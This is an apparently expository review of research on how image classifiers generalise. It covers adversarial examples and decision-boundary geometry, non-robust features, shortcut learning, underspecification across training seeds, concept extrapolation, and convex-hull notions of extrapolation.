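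If the boundary with one rival category were flat, the shortest direction would meet it at a right angle, and every perpendicular direction would run parallel to it and never reach it. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine rival categories, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions. The search found 50 for every image. It only approximates the shortest direction, but 50 close directions are still strong evidence that the boundary bends around the image in many of them. This is compatible with Fawzi's result, because 50 is a small fraction of 3,071.

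To see what happens between these directions, the researchers drew 100 random directions within each subspace, meaning all combinations of the first few directions found, and located the boundary along each. The average distance to the boundary grew mostly over the first few dimensions and slowly after that. The boundary was usually not much further away between the original directions than along them, though occasionally it was. The researchers kept only boundary points with valid pixel values, so the result doesn't cover the other sampled directions. Valid points made up at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the adversarially trained one.

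Training method affected the distances much more than architecture did. With ordinary training, the distances hardly differed between ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. Adversarial training gave the WideResNet larger distances than the ResNet, but the difference was small compared with the gap between the two training methods. This comparison covers two related designs, with one training run per CIFAR-10 network. Results on MNIST followed the same trends across five runs, although the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the MNIST images.

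To measure curvature, the team used 50 images and ten directions per image. Every boundary point had principal curvatures of both signs. The boundary curved more within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones, and more between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both kinds of subspace, but less in random ones.

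Adversarial training also changed which other labels lie nearby. Paiton and colleagues measured the mix of nearby labels by its entropy, which is low if one label dominates and high if many are equally common. In ResNet-50, entropy rose for eight of the ten categories, for instance from 1.41 to 1.98 around deer, and fell for birds and ships. In WideResNet-70, it rose for only six. Paiton and colleagues interpreted the more even mix as a sign that closeness to a label carries less information about similarity in meaning. The adversarial changes can still make more sense to a person. For example, those that turned ships into cars for the adversarially trained ResNet added shapes like wheels.

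Length is also an imperfect measure of how visible a change is. After a change of length 1.12, one of these ships could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse was still clearly recognizable after a change of length 1.2.

### Pockets, spikes and fragile features

The smooth growth of distance over 50 dimensions supports the view that adversarial examples fill large, continuous subspaces. It is evidence against two other explanations. By Paiton and colleagues' account, Christian Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2014 that adversarial examples are isolated, like small pockets of the wrong label, and Tao Yu and colleagues blamed sharp protrusions of the boundary in 2019. If either explanation were right, a slight turn away from an adversarial direction should make the boundary disappear or jump much further away.

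The distance measurements show where the label changes but not how far the new label extends, so they can't by themselves rule out a wide but thin pocket of the new label. The path experiments help rule one out, because their paths run from adversarial examples to ordinary photographs of the new category without leaving that category's region.

A fourth explanation concerns the data more than the shape of the boundary. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that people cannot interpret and that a tiny change can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they changed each training image until a network gave it a different label, relabeled the image to match, and trained a new network on the results. To a person, almost every training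 image was mislabeled, yet the new network did well on ordinary test images.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. When they chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. When they always moved the label to the next category in the list, accuracy was 33.4%. In the second version, the visible content of each picture consistently points to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it would score about zero.

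Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, collected several replies:

- Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that the changed images also contained faint traces of robust features, which could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in one version of the experiment.
- Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network that worked on ordinary test images using a completely mislabeled training set with unchanged pictures, and argued that the original experiment was a special case of learning from another model's errors.
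- Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in one particular classifier and no property of the data.

None of these replies overturned the main result, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that the sceptics replicated and extended it. But Nakkiran's reply shows that the result is incomplete. When Crawford and colleagues trained a new network on adversarial examples built to fool one network but not others, its test accuracy was only 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, so it learned almost nothing useful from these images.

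To measure how common each kind is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights. If an adversarial change also shifts the copies' average output, it probably exploits a feature of the data. If their output barely changes, it is a bug in one network. When no pixel value could change by more than 1 brightness level, about 64% of successful adversarial examples for an ordinary ResNet-50 counted as bugs by the loosest of three thresholds. The share fell to 40% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8. Random cropping, rotation and similar alterations restored the original label for about 86% of bugs, while ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label in 95% of cases.

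This suggests the answer depends on distance. When Crawford and colleagues attacked an ordinary network using only the gradients of the other copies, which limits the attack to shared features, the smallest successful change averaged 0.38 in length. The boundary in Paiton's ordinary network was within 0.25 of almost every image. The two networks were trained differently, and an attack without the target's own gradient probably overshoots. Still, the nearest stretch of boundary may often be peculiar to one network, and fragile features may determine it slightly further out. Adversarial training raised the average length for shared features to 1.61 and also protected against small changes that exploit bugs.

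The bugs lay in sharp dips of the loss, which is hard to reconcile with a boundary that has no sharp protrusions. But the measurements are not directly comparable, because Crawford and colleagues examined the loss around the altered image, while Paiton and colleagues examined the boundary around the original.

Researchers also disagree about whether robust features are enough to make a network robust. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features. In the replication, a network trained normally on that set had a robust accuracy of 2.0% against changes of 8 brightness levels, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues report that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this gap as a sign that robust features alone are insufficient. They instead attribute the gap to the network relearning fragile features from the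 supposedly robust pictures, because most of its adversarial examples at that size also affected the copies.

### How much boundary there is

Distance and curvature describe the boundary at single points. Burfitt and colleagues estimate the boundary's total volume (length for a curve, area for a surface, and the equivalent in higher dimensions) within a chosen part of the input space. They expected a smaller volume to mean a simpler boundary and fewer errors on new images.

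Measuring the boundary's area directly is impractical, so the researchers estimate the volume of a thin layer around it. If the layer extends a small distance ε to either side, its volume is about 2ε times the boundary's area, by a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. They draw 100,000 random points, run a fast one-step attack from each, and record the share whose label changes when the point moves by ε or less. The chance that sampling error puts this share off by 0.01 or more is about two in a billion, whatever the number of dimensions. The result is a lower limit because the attack can miss a nearby boundary.

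The team measured one region made up of small cubes around training images and another made up of small cubes around boundary points between training images with different labels. They varied dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting.

In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the picture, the boundary volume near training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. For MNIST with one training procedure, accuracy peaked at a rate of 0.4 and volume was lowest at 0.3. With another procedure, accuracy kept rising and volume kept falling over the whole range of dropout rates. The volume between categories, however, generally increased with dropout. The inverse relation between boundary volume and accuracy therefore holds only near the training data.

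Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer, gave less consistent results. On MNIST, the volume near training images was again lowest at about the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume fell across the whole range of dropout rates, and accuracy peaked where the volume between categories was highest. On CIFAR-10, accuracy had three small peaks, each at a low point of the volume between categories. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy coincides with a turning point in one of the two volumes. Some of these matches could be coincidences, though, because both curves are noisy and a high or low point in either one counts as a match.

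### Why a large region can have its edge nearby almost everywhere

In high dimensions, even the simplest boundary separates large connected regions yet lies close to almost every image.

All images with values between 0 and 1 form a cube, and a flat boundary through its centre c divides it into two connected, convex halves. The distance from a random image x to the boundary is |w·(x − c)|, where w is the direction of length 1 at right angles to the boundary. Each input value adds w_i²/12 to the average squared distance, and the w_i² sum to 1, so the typical distance is √(1/12), or about 0.29, regardless of the number of dimensions. The distance between two random images grows with dimension. Its average square is n/6, where n is the number of input values. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, this is 512, so the typical distance is 22.6. A typical random image of that size is therefore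 almost 80 times closer to the boundary than to another random image.

The same example shows why random noise rarely changes a label. In 3,072 dimensions, typically only about 1/55 of a random change's length lies in the direction of the boundary, so the change must be about 16 long to cover a distance of 0.29.

This calculation applies to random points in the cube, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of it. A boundary could in principle stay far from every photograph, and adversarial training does increase that distance.

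Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain the closeness by how widely each category spreads through the input space. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen category a probability above 0.9. After collecting many such images, they calculated the effective number of dimensions

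d = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the images along D perpendicular axes. The result is D if the images vary equally along all the axes, and 1 if they vary along only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network it was about 3,060 out of 3,072, while photographs of a single category gave about 10.

To connect this number to distance, Salvatore and colleagues modelled a category as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. The average squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

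(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. Each dimension that the ellipsoid doesn't extend into adds 1/6. The first term is about 509 for d = 20 but only 2 for d = 3,060, and the second term depends on how large the ellipsoid is.

They then compared 18 networks. Those with higher robust accuracy had fewer effective dimensions, down to about 250, and their high-confidence images lay further from the starting noise. These two measurements are linked, however, because a search that moves random noise only a short way keeps most of the noise's variation in every dimension, which almost guarantees a high dimension count. In the most robust networks, some searches for the categories with the fewest effective dimensions turned noise into recognisable horses, dogs and deer.

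## What the training examples leave undecided

Adversarial training moves the boundary several times further from a photograph than ordinary training does, although both use the same labels. The labels therefore don't fix where the boundary runs. The general argument has four steps:

1. Many functions give every training example its correct label.
2. These functions can give different labels to inputs that are not among the examples.
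3. The training method settles on one of the functions.
4. The labels contain no reason to prefer the function that matches the intended category over the others that fit.

A network can therefore learn every training example and still put the boundary in the wrong place elsewhere. But a training method could arrive at the intended function most of the time, and only experiments can show how often it does.

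### Two features that always agree

Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and labels the input positive if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is above zero. It has two training examples, (1, 3) with a positive label and (−1, −3) with a negative one. Any weights for which w1 + 3·w2 is above zero classify both examples correctly. The weights (1, 0), which use only x1, and the weights (0, 1), which use only x2, both meet this condition. However, the first pair of weights labels the input (1, −3) positive, and the second labels it negative.

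Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss adds a multiple of the positive example to the weights and subtracts a multiple of the negative one. Both changes are positive multiples of (1, 3), so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1 to 3. With weights (1, 3), the input (1, −3) scores 1 − 9 = −8 and gets the negative label. The second feature is three times as large as the first and has three times the weight, so its contribution to the score is nine times as large.

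Changing the units would reverse this. If the second feature were recorded in units ten times as large, the examples would be (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3), and the conflicting input would score 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

The starting weights matter too. With weights (6, −2), both training examples score zero, just as they do with weights of zero. The same amount of training then leads to (7, 1) instead of (1, 3). Both classifiers score 10 on the positive example and −10 on the negative one, so their losses are identical, but the conflicting input (1, −3) scores 4 with weights (7, 1) and −8 with (1, 3). Further training would eventually make them agree on its label, but training slows down as the loss shrinks. At a step size of 0.1, the training examples reach scores of 10 and −10 after about 22,000 steps, while the classifier that started at (6, −2) changes its label for the conflicting input only after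 about 3.3 million.

### Shortcuts and simple rules

Real images contain many features that agree with each other in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a rule that works on the training images and on test images from the same source but fails elsewhere. Even their stars and moons allowed a third rule besides shape and position, because the moons were smaller and had fewer white pixels. Among their real cases is a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and different hospitals had different rates of pneumonia. (The fragile features behind adversarial examples are shortcuts too, but people can't see them.)

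In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) asked which features a network uses when several predict the same label. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature. In one dataset, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Shuffling the digits among the test pictures reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs hardly changed it, so the network had ignored the photographs, which were the more complex half.

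The networks relied on the simplest feature even when this reduced their accuracy. They did so in an artificial dataset where a straight cut along that feature could classify at most 95% of the examples correctly, while each of the more complex features could classify all of them. Shah and colleagues only conjectured that such an extreme bias extends beyond their own datasets, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that researchers had measured simplicity bias mainly in small networks.

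Later work makes the preference depend on the circumstances. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified model that a shortcut feature is learned faster early in training if it is simple enough and agrees with the label often enough. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the amount of data. They treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost

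L + N·D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost.

Suppose a colour rule has L = 100 and D = 0.3, a shape rule has L = 1,000 and D = 0.1, and a rule that also uses a large set of arbitrary watermarks has L = 10,000 and D = 0. The colour rule has the lowest total, L + ND, up to N = 4,500 examples, the shape rule has the lowest between 4,500 and 90,000, and the watermark rule has the lowest above 90,000. Adding data therefore first replaces a crude shortcut with the shape rule, but may later favour a complicated shortcut. More varied data makes colour less predictive, so the switch from colour to shape happens at a smaller N.

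Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, using digits that also carried a colour and a watermark. The networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. This is a single, partly artificial task, and nobody knows the values of L and D in ordinary photographs.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects which rule a network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added one bright pixel to every MNIST image, whose position revealed the digit. They then tested networks on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. A network trained with ordinary gradient descent classified images by the handwriting more often than by the pixel. One trained on the same images with Muon, a newer and faster optimiser used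 for the language model DeepSeek-V4, classified them by the pixel more often.

Dragutinović and colleagues explain this with a result for simplified networks, in which gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. If this explanation is right, gradient descent should lose its advantage once the shortcut is the stronger feature. It did when they made the pixel brighter, much as changing the units reversed the label of (1, −3).

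### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

A shortcut can be the most accurate rule available for data from the training source. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give the example of skin photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink may reflect something the doctors knew that isn't visible in the picture, so a network that ignored it would make more errors on the test set.

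D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on held-back examples but behave differently on other inputs. One of these networks may have learned the intended rule, but their scores on the held-back examples don't show which one. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on altered ones.

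They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had learned from about 300 million images before its training on ImageNet. The table shows how often two copies of the same network gave an image different labels. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The middle column includes only the ImageNet categories that ObjectNet also covers.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet, shared categories | ObjectNet |
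|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 24.5% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 9.4% | 25.3% |

For both kinds of network, two copies disagreed more than twice as often on ObjectNet as on comparable ImageNet pictures. The copies also made many of the same mistakes. A ResNet-50 labelled 25.9% of the ObjectNet images correctly, yet two copies agreed on 49.1%, so they must have given the same wrong label to at least 23%.

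D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

The seed can also affect how far the boundary lies from an input. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof rules out any change of label within a small distance. Over ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the gap between the best and worst networks was 83%. In an earlier study of ResNet-50, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1% over 50 seeds.

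### Where separately trained networks agree

Close to ordinary images, separate training runs often produce similar boundaries. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took the plane through three random CIFAR-10 images and compared the labels that two separately trained networks gave to 2,500 points on it. With ordinary gradient descent, the share of points given the same label, averaged over 500 planes, was 83.7% for ResNet-18, 80.9% for VGG, 75.1% for a small vision transformer and 66.5% for MLP-Mixer, a design without convolutions. The two lower scores may partly reflect weaker networks, since the transformer's test accuracy was only about 75%.

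Convolutional networks of different designs had similar decision regions, and the widest ones agreed most. When the researchers gave 20% of the training images wrong labels and made ResNet-18 just wide enough to memorise them, its regions split into many small fragments that differed from run to run. The boundaries were smoother again in networks twice as wide.

Networks also tend to make the same errors on familiar kinds of image. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies learned the images in nearly the same order and usually gave the same label, even when it was wrong. They agreed less on photographs from a collection of indoor scenes and least on random noise, though still more often than by chance.

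This agreement depends on the labels having a pattern that training can find. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and 20 with the same fixed set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels disagreed little on new images. Those trained on random labels agreed almost perfectly on the training images once they had memorised them, but on new images their confidence and their disagreement both kept growing. Replacing the images with random pixels gave a similar result. All the networks had the same design and optimiser, so these alone can't explain why networks usually agree.

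Networks that give the same labels may still compute different scores. In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) found two networks with similar accuracy and similar disagreement with the group average, but one gave much less certain predictions for many images. In *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, Snapp and Shamir (2021) obtained different predictions even from pairs of networks with a single hidden unit.

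Disagreement can serve as a warning because it can be measured without labels. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) cites a 2022 result by Yiding Jiang and colleagues that the disagreement rate between two runs closely estimates the error rate on new images from the same source as the training data. The estimate would have been rough for the ResNet-50 copies above, which disagreed on 16% of ImageNet images and got 24% wrong. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) predicts from an image alone where networks' internal representations will differ. A predictor trained on ImageNet also worked on other datasets, though better on some than others.

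Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. If every network sorted stars and moons by position, they would all agree and all be wrong.

### Extending a definition or a distinction

In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong contrasts ostensive definitions with distinctions. In an ostensive definition, someone teaches a word by pointing to examples, and the learner generalises to a natural category. A distinction only has to separate members of the category from everything else in the learner's surroundings. Someone who had seen only small black dogs, and no other small black things, could tell dogs apart by the rule "small and black". In a wider world, extending the definition would include poodles and Saint Bernards, while extending the distinction would exclude white poodles and include black rocks. Armstrong argues that neural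 networks typically learn and extend a distinction.

Both extensions fit the original examples, so the contrast doesn't settle which is correct. It does suggest that people usually choose well because they learn the new word already knowing that dogs are animals, and that animals vary in colour and change their posture. Armstrong proposes giving an algorithm similar knowledge, for instance through pictures of many other animals in different poses.

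The weak point is the word "natural", because Armstrong concedes that a set of examples may have several natural extensions and that the outcome can depend on the order in which new cases appear. A learner who first meets wolves and Saint Bernards might accept both as dogs, then extend the category to something like "dog-wolves". One commenter accepted the general point but found this example unconvincing.

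In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman applied the idea to an old story about a military network meant to find tanks in photographs of forests. The network did well on the original set of photographs but no better than chance on a new set, because the original pictures with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. The story is probably apocryphal, so the researchers recreated it. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The classifier separated the training pictures perfectly. On new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, more than half of the images it rated most tank-like contained no tank.

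Their remedy is to keep several hypotheses and ask a person which is meant:

1. Find two or more classifiers that fit the labelled images but rely on different features.
2. Run them on unlabelled images and pick out those on which they disagree most.
3. Show these images to a person, who decides which classifier has the intended category.

In the tank experiment, the two images on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show that one responded to brightness and the other to tanks. The tank classifier then sorted the unlabelled images correctly. The experiment is more a demonstration than a test, because Leask and colleagues displayed 30 unlabelled images, gave no accuracy figures and didn't explain how their program found the tank classifier. When a reader asked for technical details, the reply referred to earlier posts and a forthcoming paper.

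Finding classifiers that differ in the right way is also hard. Shah and colleagues found that ensembles, groups of separately trained networks, did not remove simplicity bias on their datasets, because every member could rely on the same simple feature. The program therefore has to force the classifiers to differ. It also needs unlabelled images in which one feature appears without the other. If every available picture of a tank shows sunshine and every picture without one shows clouds, the brightness rule and the tank rule never disagree, so labelling these pictures would not show which rule is intended.

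A single answer may leave many rules possible. In the two-number example, the weights that fit both training examples can point in any direction within a 180-degree range. If a person labels (1, −3) positive, the range narrows to 37 degrees, but a negative label narrows it only to 143. With thousands of features instead of two, a few questions might not be enough to settle the rule. If an input is strange enough, the person may not have an intended answer.

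### When data and design settle the choice

Many researchers would say that large, varied datasets and sensible network designs usually determine which rule a network learns in practice. Design can rule out some shortcuts entirely. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned to tell stars from moons by their position, because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

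The optimiser can also affect how a network generalises. Dragutinović and colleagues gave a small network a task with seven input formats and seven output formats, in which the same rule connected every pair. They trained it on 14 of the 49 pairs. With gradient descent, the network learned the shared rule and gave correct answers for the 35 pairs it had never seen. A simplified version of Muon fitted the 14 training pairs equally well but failed on the others, so fitting the training data did not require learning the shared rule.

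There is also evidence that data helps. BiT disagreed with its copies about half as often as ResNet-50 did with its own, and was twice as accurate on ObjectNet, but it was also a larger network, so data can't account for all of the improvement. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites studies that found that more accurate models rely less on backgrounds, and that reliance on shortcuts depends more on the training data than on the training method. *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP is less easily misled by shortcuts than simple linear classifiers are, and that larger versions of CLIP do better than smaller ones.

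Larger models and more training data have not eliminated the problem. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in front of 20 different backgrounds each. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some categories to more than 50 points for others. Flaws in the edited images could account for some of this loss.

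Relying on the background does little harm as long as objects appear in their usual places. Agarwal and colleagues attributed only 9.1% of CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs to the background, and 46.6% to confusion between similar categories, such as two species of ape. They also found that backgrounds explained few of the errors on CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs meant to expose reliance on backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that backgrounds alone can't account for the accuracy gaps there.

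In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in chat models that accept images. For each type of object, they listed things that often appear beside it, ranked photographs by how clearly each cue was present, and asked the models whether the object was there. GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in everyday photographs when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When no hydrant was present, it reported one seven times more often in street scenes than in random pictures.

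All five models in the study had such gaps, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026. Warning a model about the misleading cue in the prompt made no meaningful difference. The figures are closer to a worst case than an average, because the researchers chose the cue with the largest effect for each object. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, so leading models may do better.

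## What counts as extrapolation

Researchers use "extrapolation" to describe at least five situations. One is labelling a picture of a familiar object in a setting where it rarely appears, such as a fire hydrant in a warehouse.

| Sense | Training examples | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the convex hull | The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Low probability | Values close to 0 or close to 10 | 5 |
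| Outside the range of a relevant feature | Digits 10 to 20 pixels tall | A digit 40 pixels tall |
| New combination of familiar features | Red squares and blue circles | A red circle |
| Changed relation between input and label | 7 cm apples with the label "large" | 7 cm apples, after the shop starts calling them "medium" |

An input can count as extrapolation in one sense and not in another. The point (3, 3) lies outside the triangle of the three training points, although both its coordinates are within the range from 0 to 4. The value 5 lies within the range of the training values, but few of them are near it. The apples are ordinary training inputs, and only the correct answer has changed. In the first four rows, the inputs change while the correct labelling rule stays the same, which *Contextures* (2025) calls covariate shift.

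Some low-probability inputs are ones the source can produce but hasn't yet. A standard bell curve gives a value above 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, so a sample of 50,000 very probably contains none. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) points out that models often have to extrapolate even to inputs the source can produce.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) divides the first row further. It uses "hyperpolation" for inputs outside the affine hull, the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains all the training points. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training picture, a picture where that pixel is grey lies outside the affine hull. Since black has the value zero, plain gradient descent never changes the first-layer weights on that pixel, so the network's response to a grey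 corner depends partly on that pixel's random initial weights.

### The convex hull argument

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that networks almost never interpolate on data with more than about 100 dimensions. Their definition uses the convex hull of the training points x₁ to x_N, which is the set of all weighted averages

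x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N,

where no λ is negative and the λs sum to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. A network interpolates if the new input lies in the hull, and extrapolates if it doesn't.

The paper's argument rests on a theorem it attributes to Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. As the paper states it, the theorem gives the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N points, all drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, this chance tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 10^13 points.

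The convex hull of N random points in a d-dimensional ball fills the ball only when N is extremely large. *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* (Sidorov, 2018) uses a known limit: the hull takes up at most N/2^d of the ball. With 10^13 points in 100 dimensions, that is less than one part in 10^16. Some points start to fall inside the hull of the others when N is about 2^(d/2), long before the hull fills the ball, because any of the N points could be the first to do so. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues, 2018) proves that the hull fills the ball only when N reaches about d^((d+1)/2). For Gaussian data, which follow a bell curve in every direction, it gives a threshold of about e^(d/2). These thresholds are exact only in the limit of many dimensions, so the numbers below show only the scale.

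| Dimensions | Threshold in Balestriero's version | Threshold for a ball | Threshold for Gaussian data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 | 5 × 10^13 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 1,092 | 8 × 10^22 | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 10^13 | 10^101 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10^115 | 10^1,136 | 10^170 |

The corrected thresholds make the argument stronger, because they put the hull even further out of reach.

The Gaussian threshold comes from comparing two distances. A new point typically lies √d from the centre. Along the line from the centre to that point, the training points' positions follow a standard bell curve, and the largest of N such values is about √(2 ln N). If √d is larger, a flat surface separates the new point from all the training points, so the new point is outside their hull. The two distances are equal when N = e^(d/2). With 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 training points, the new point is about 55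 units out, while the furthest training point in that direction is less than 5 units out.

The effect appears even in a few dimensions. Ruis (2021), in a post also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, reports that a new point has about an even chance of falling inside the convex hull of 10 Gaussian points in a plane, but that the same chance requires more than 250 points in seven dimensions.

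Photographs are not Gaussian, so Balestriero and colleagues also measured real datasets. They cropped images to a central patch or shrank them, and found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of pixel values rose, becoming negligible well before the images reached full size. They repeated the test on 512 activations from a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, using 10, 20 or 30 activations at a time, and on random weighted sums of the pixels for comparison. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull.

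| Dataset | Random sums: 10 | 20 | 30 | Activations: 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 | 12 | 0 | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | 89 | 41 | 15 | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 81 | 48 | 22 | 90 | 26 | 1 |

The steep fall between 10 and 30 dimensions roughly matches the Gaussian thresholds for training sets of 50,000 to a million images, the sizes used here. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the networks people use extrapolate nearly all the time, and that extrapolation in this sense therefore can't be a sign of poor performance.

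### Whether leaving the hull predicts errors

If nearly all test images are outside the hull, knowing that an image is outside can't help predict whether the network will classify it correctly. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) makes the same objection to using the hull to identify out-of-distribution inputs.

Images inside the hull are no easier for a network to classify. In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) replaced every CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the hull of the training images, and a network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements are blends of training images. Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021) note in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* that most of them look vague and would be hard for a person to classify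 too.

Distance from the training set's convex hull might still be informative when every test image lies outside it. In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, Yousefzadeh (2021) found this to be the case for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The furthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, less than the average distance of 4,838 between two training images. The distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. Random points would have been much further away, so the test images are clearly related to the training images.

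Yousefzadeh therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation within the "scope" of the training set from extrapolation beyond it, such as giving a CIFAR-10 network a liver scan. This fits how people use classifiers, but "scope" has no geometric definition here. Distance in pixels is a poor substitute, because the CIFAR-10 images furthest from the hull were mostly very white or very black pictures rather than pictures of strange objects. There is some evidence that distance matters in simpler settings. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite a 2020 study by Taylor Webb and colleagues, in which networks solved visual analogies less well as the objects' brightness, size or position moved further from the hull of the training data.

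The most direct test comes from chemistry. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (2021), Zeni, Anelli and colleagues studied models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, using data on water and ice, six chemical elements, and clusters of 13 gold atoms. When they described each atom's surroundings with only two numbers, all the test cases were inside the convex hull of the training data. With 10 to 20 numbers, almost none were. The models reached their best accuracy only when the descriptions used enough numbers to put most test cases outside the hull.

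Zeni and colleagues then estimated how densely the training data covered the area around each test case, using

density = (k − 1) / (M·V),

where M is the number of training points and V is the volume that holds the k nearest ones. Errors in the predicted forces were larger where the density was lower, whereas being inside or outside the hull gave no information about accuracy. The exact relation varied with the material, the model and the way of describing the atoms. These were also linear models, so the result supports density as a guide for neural networks only by analogy.

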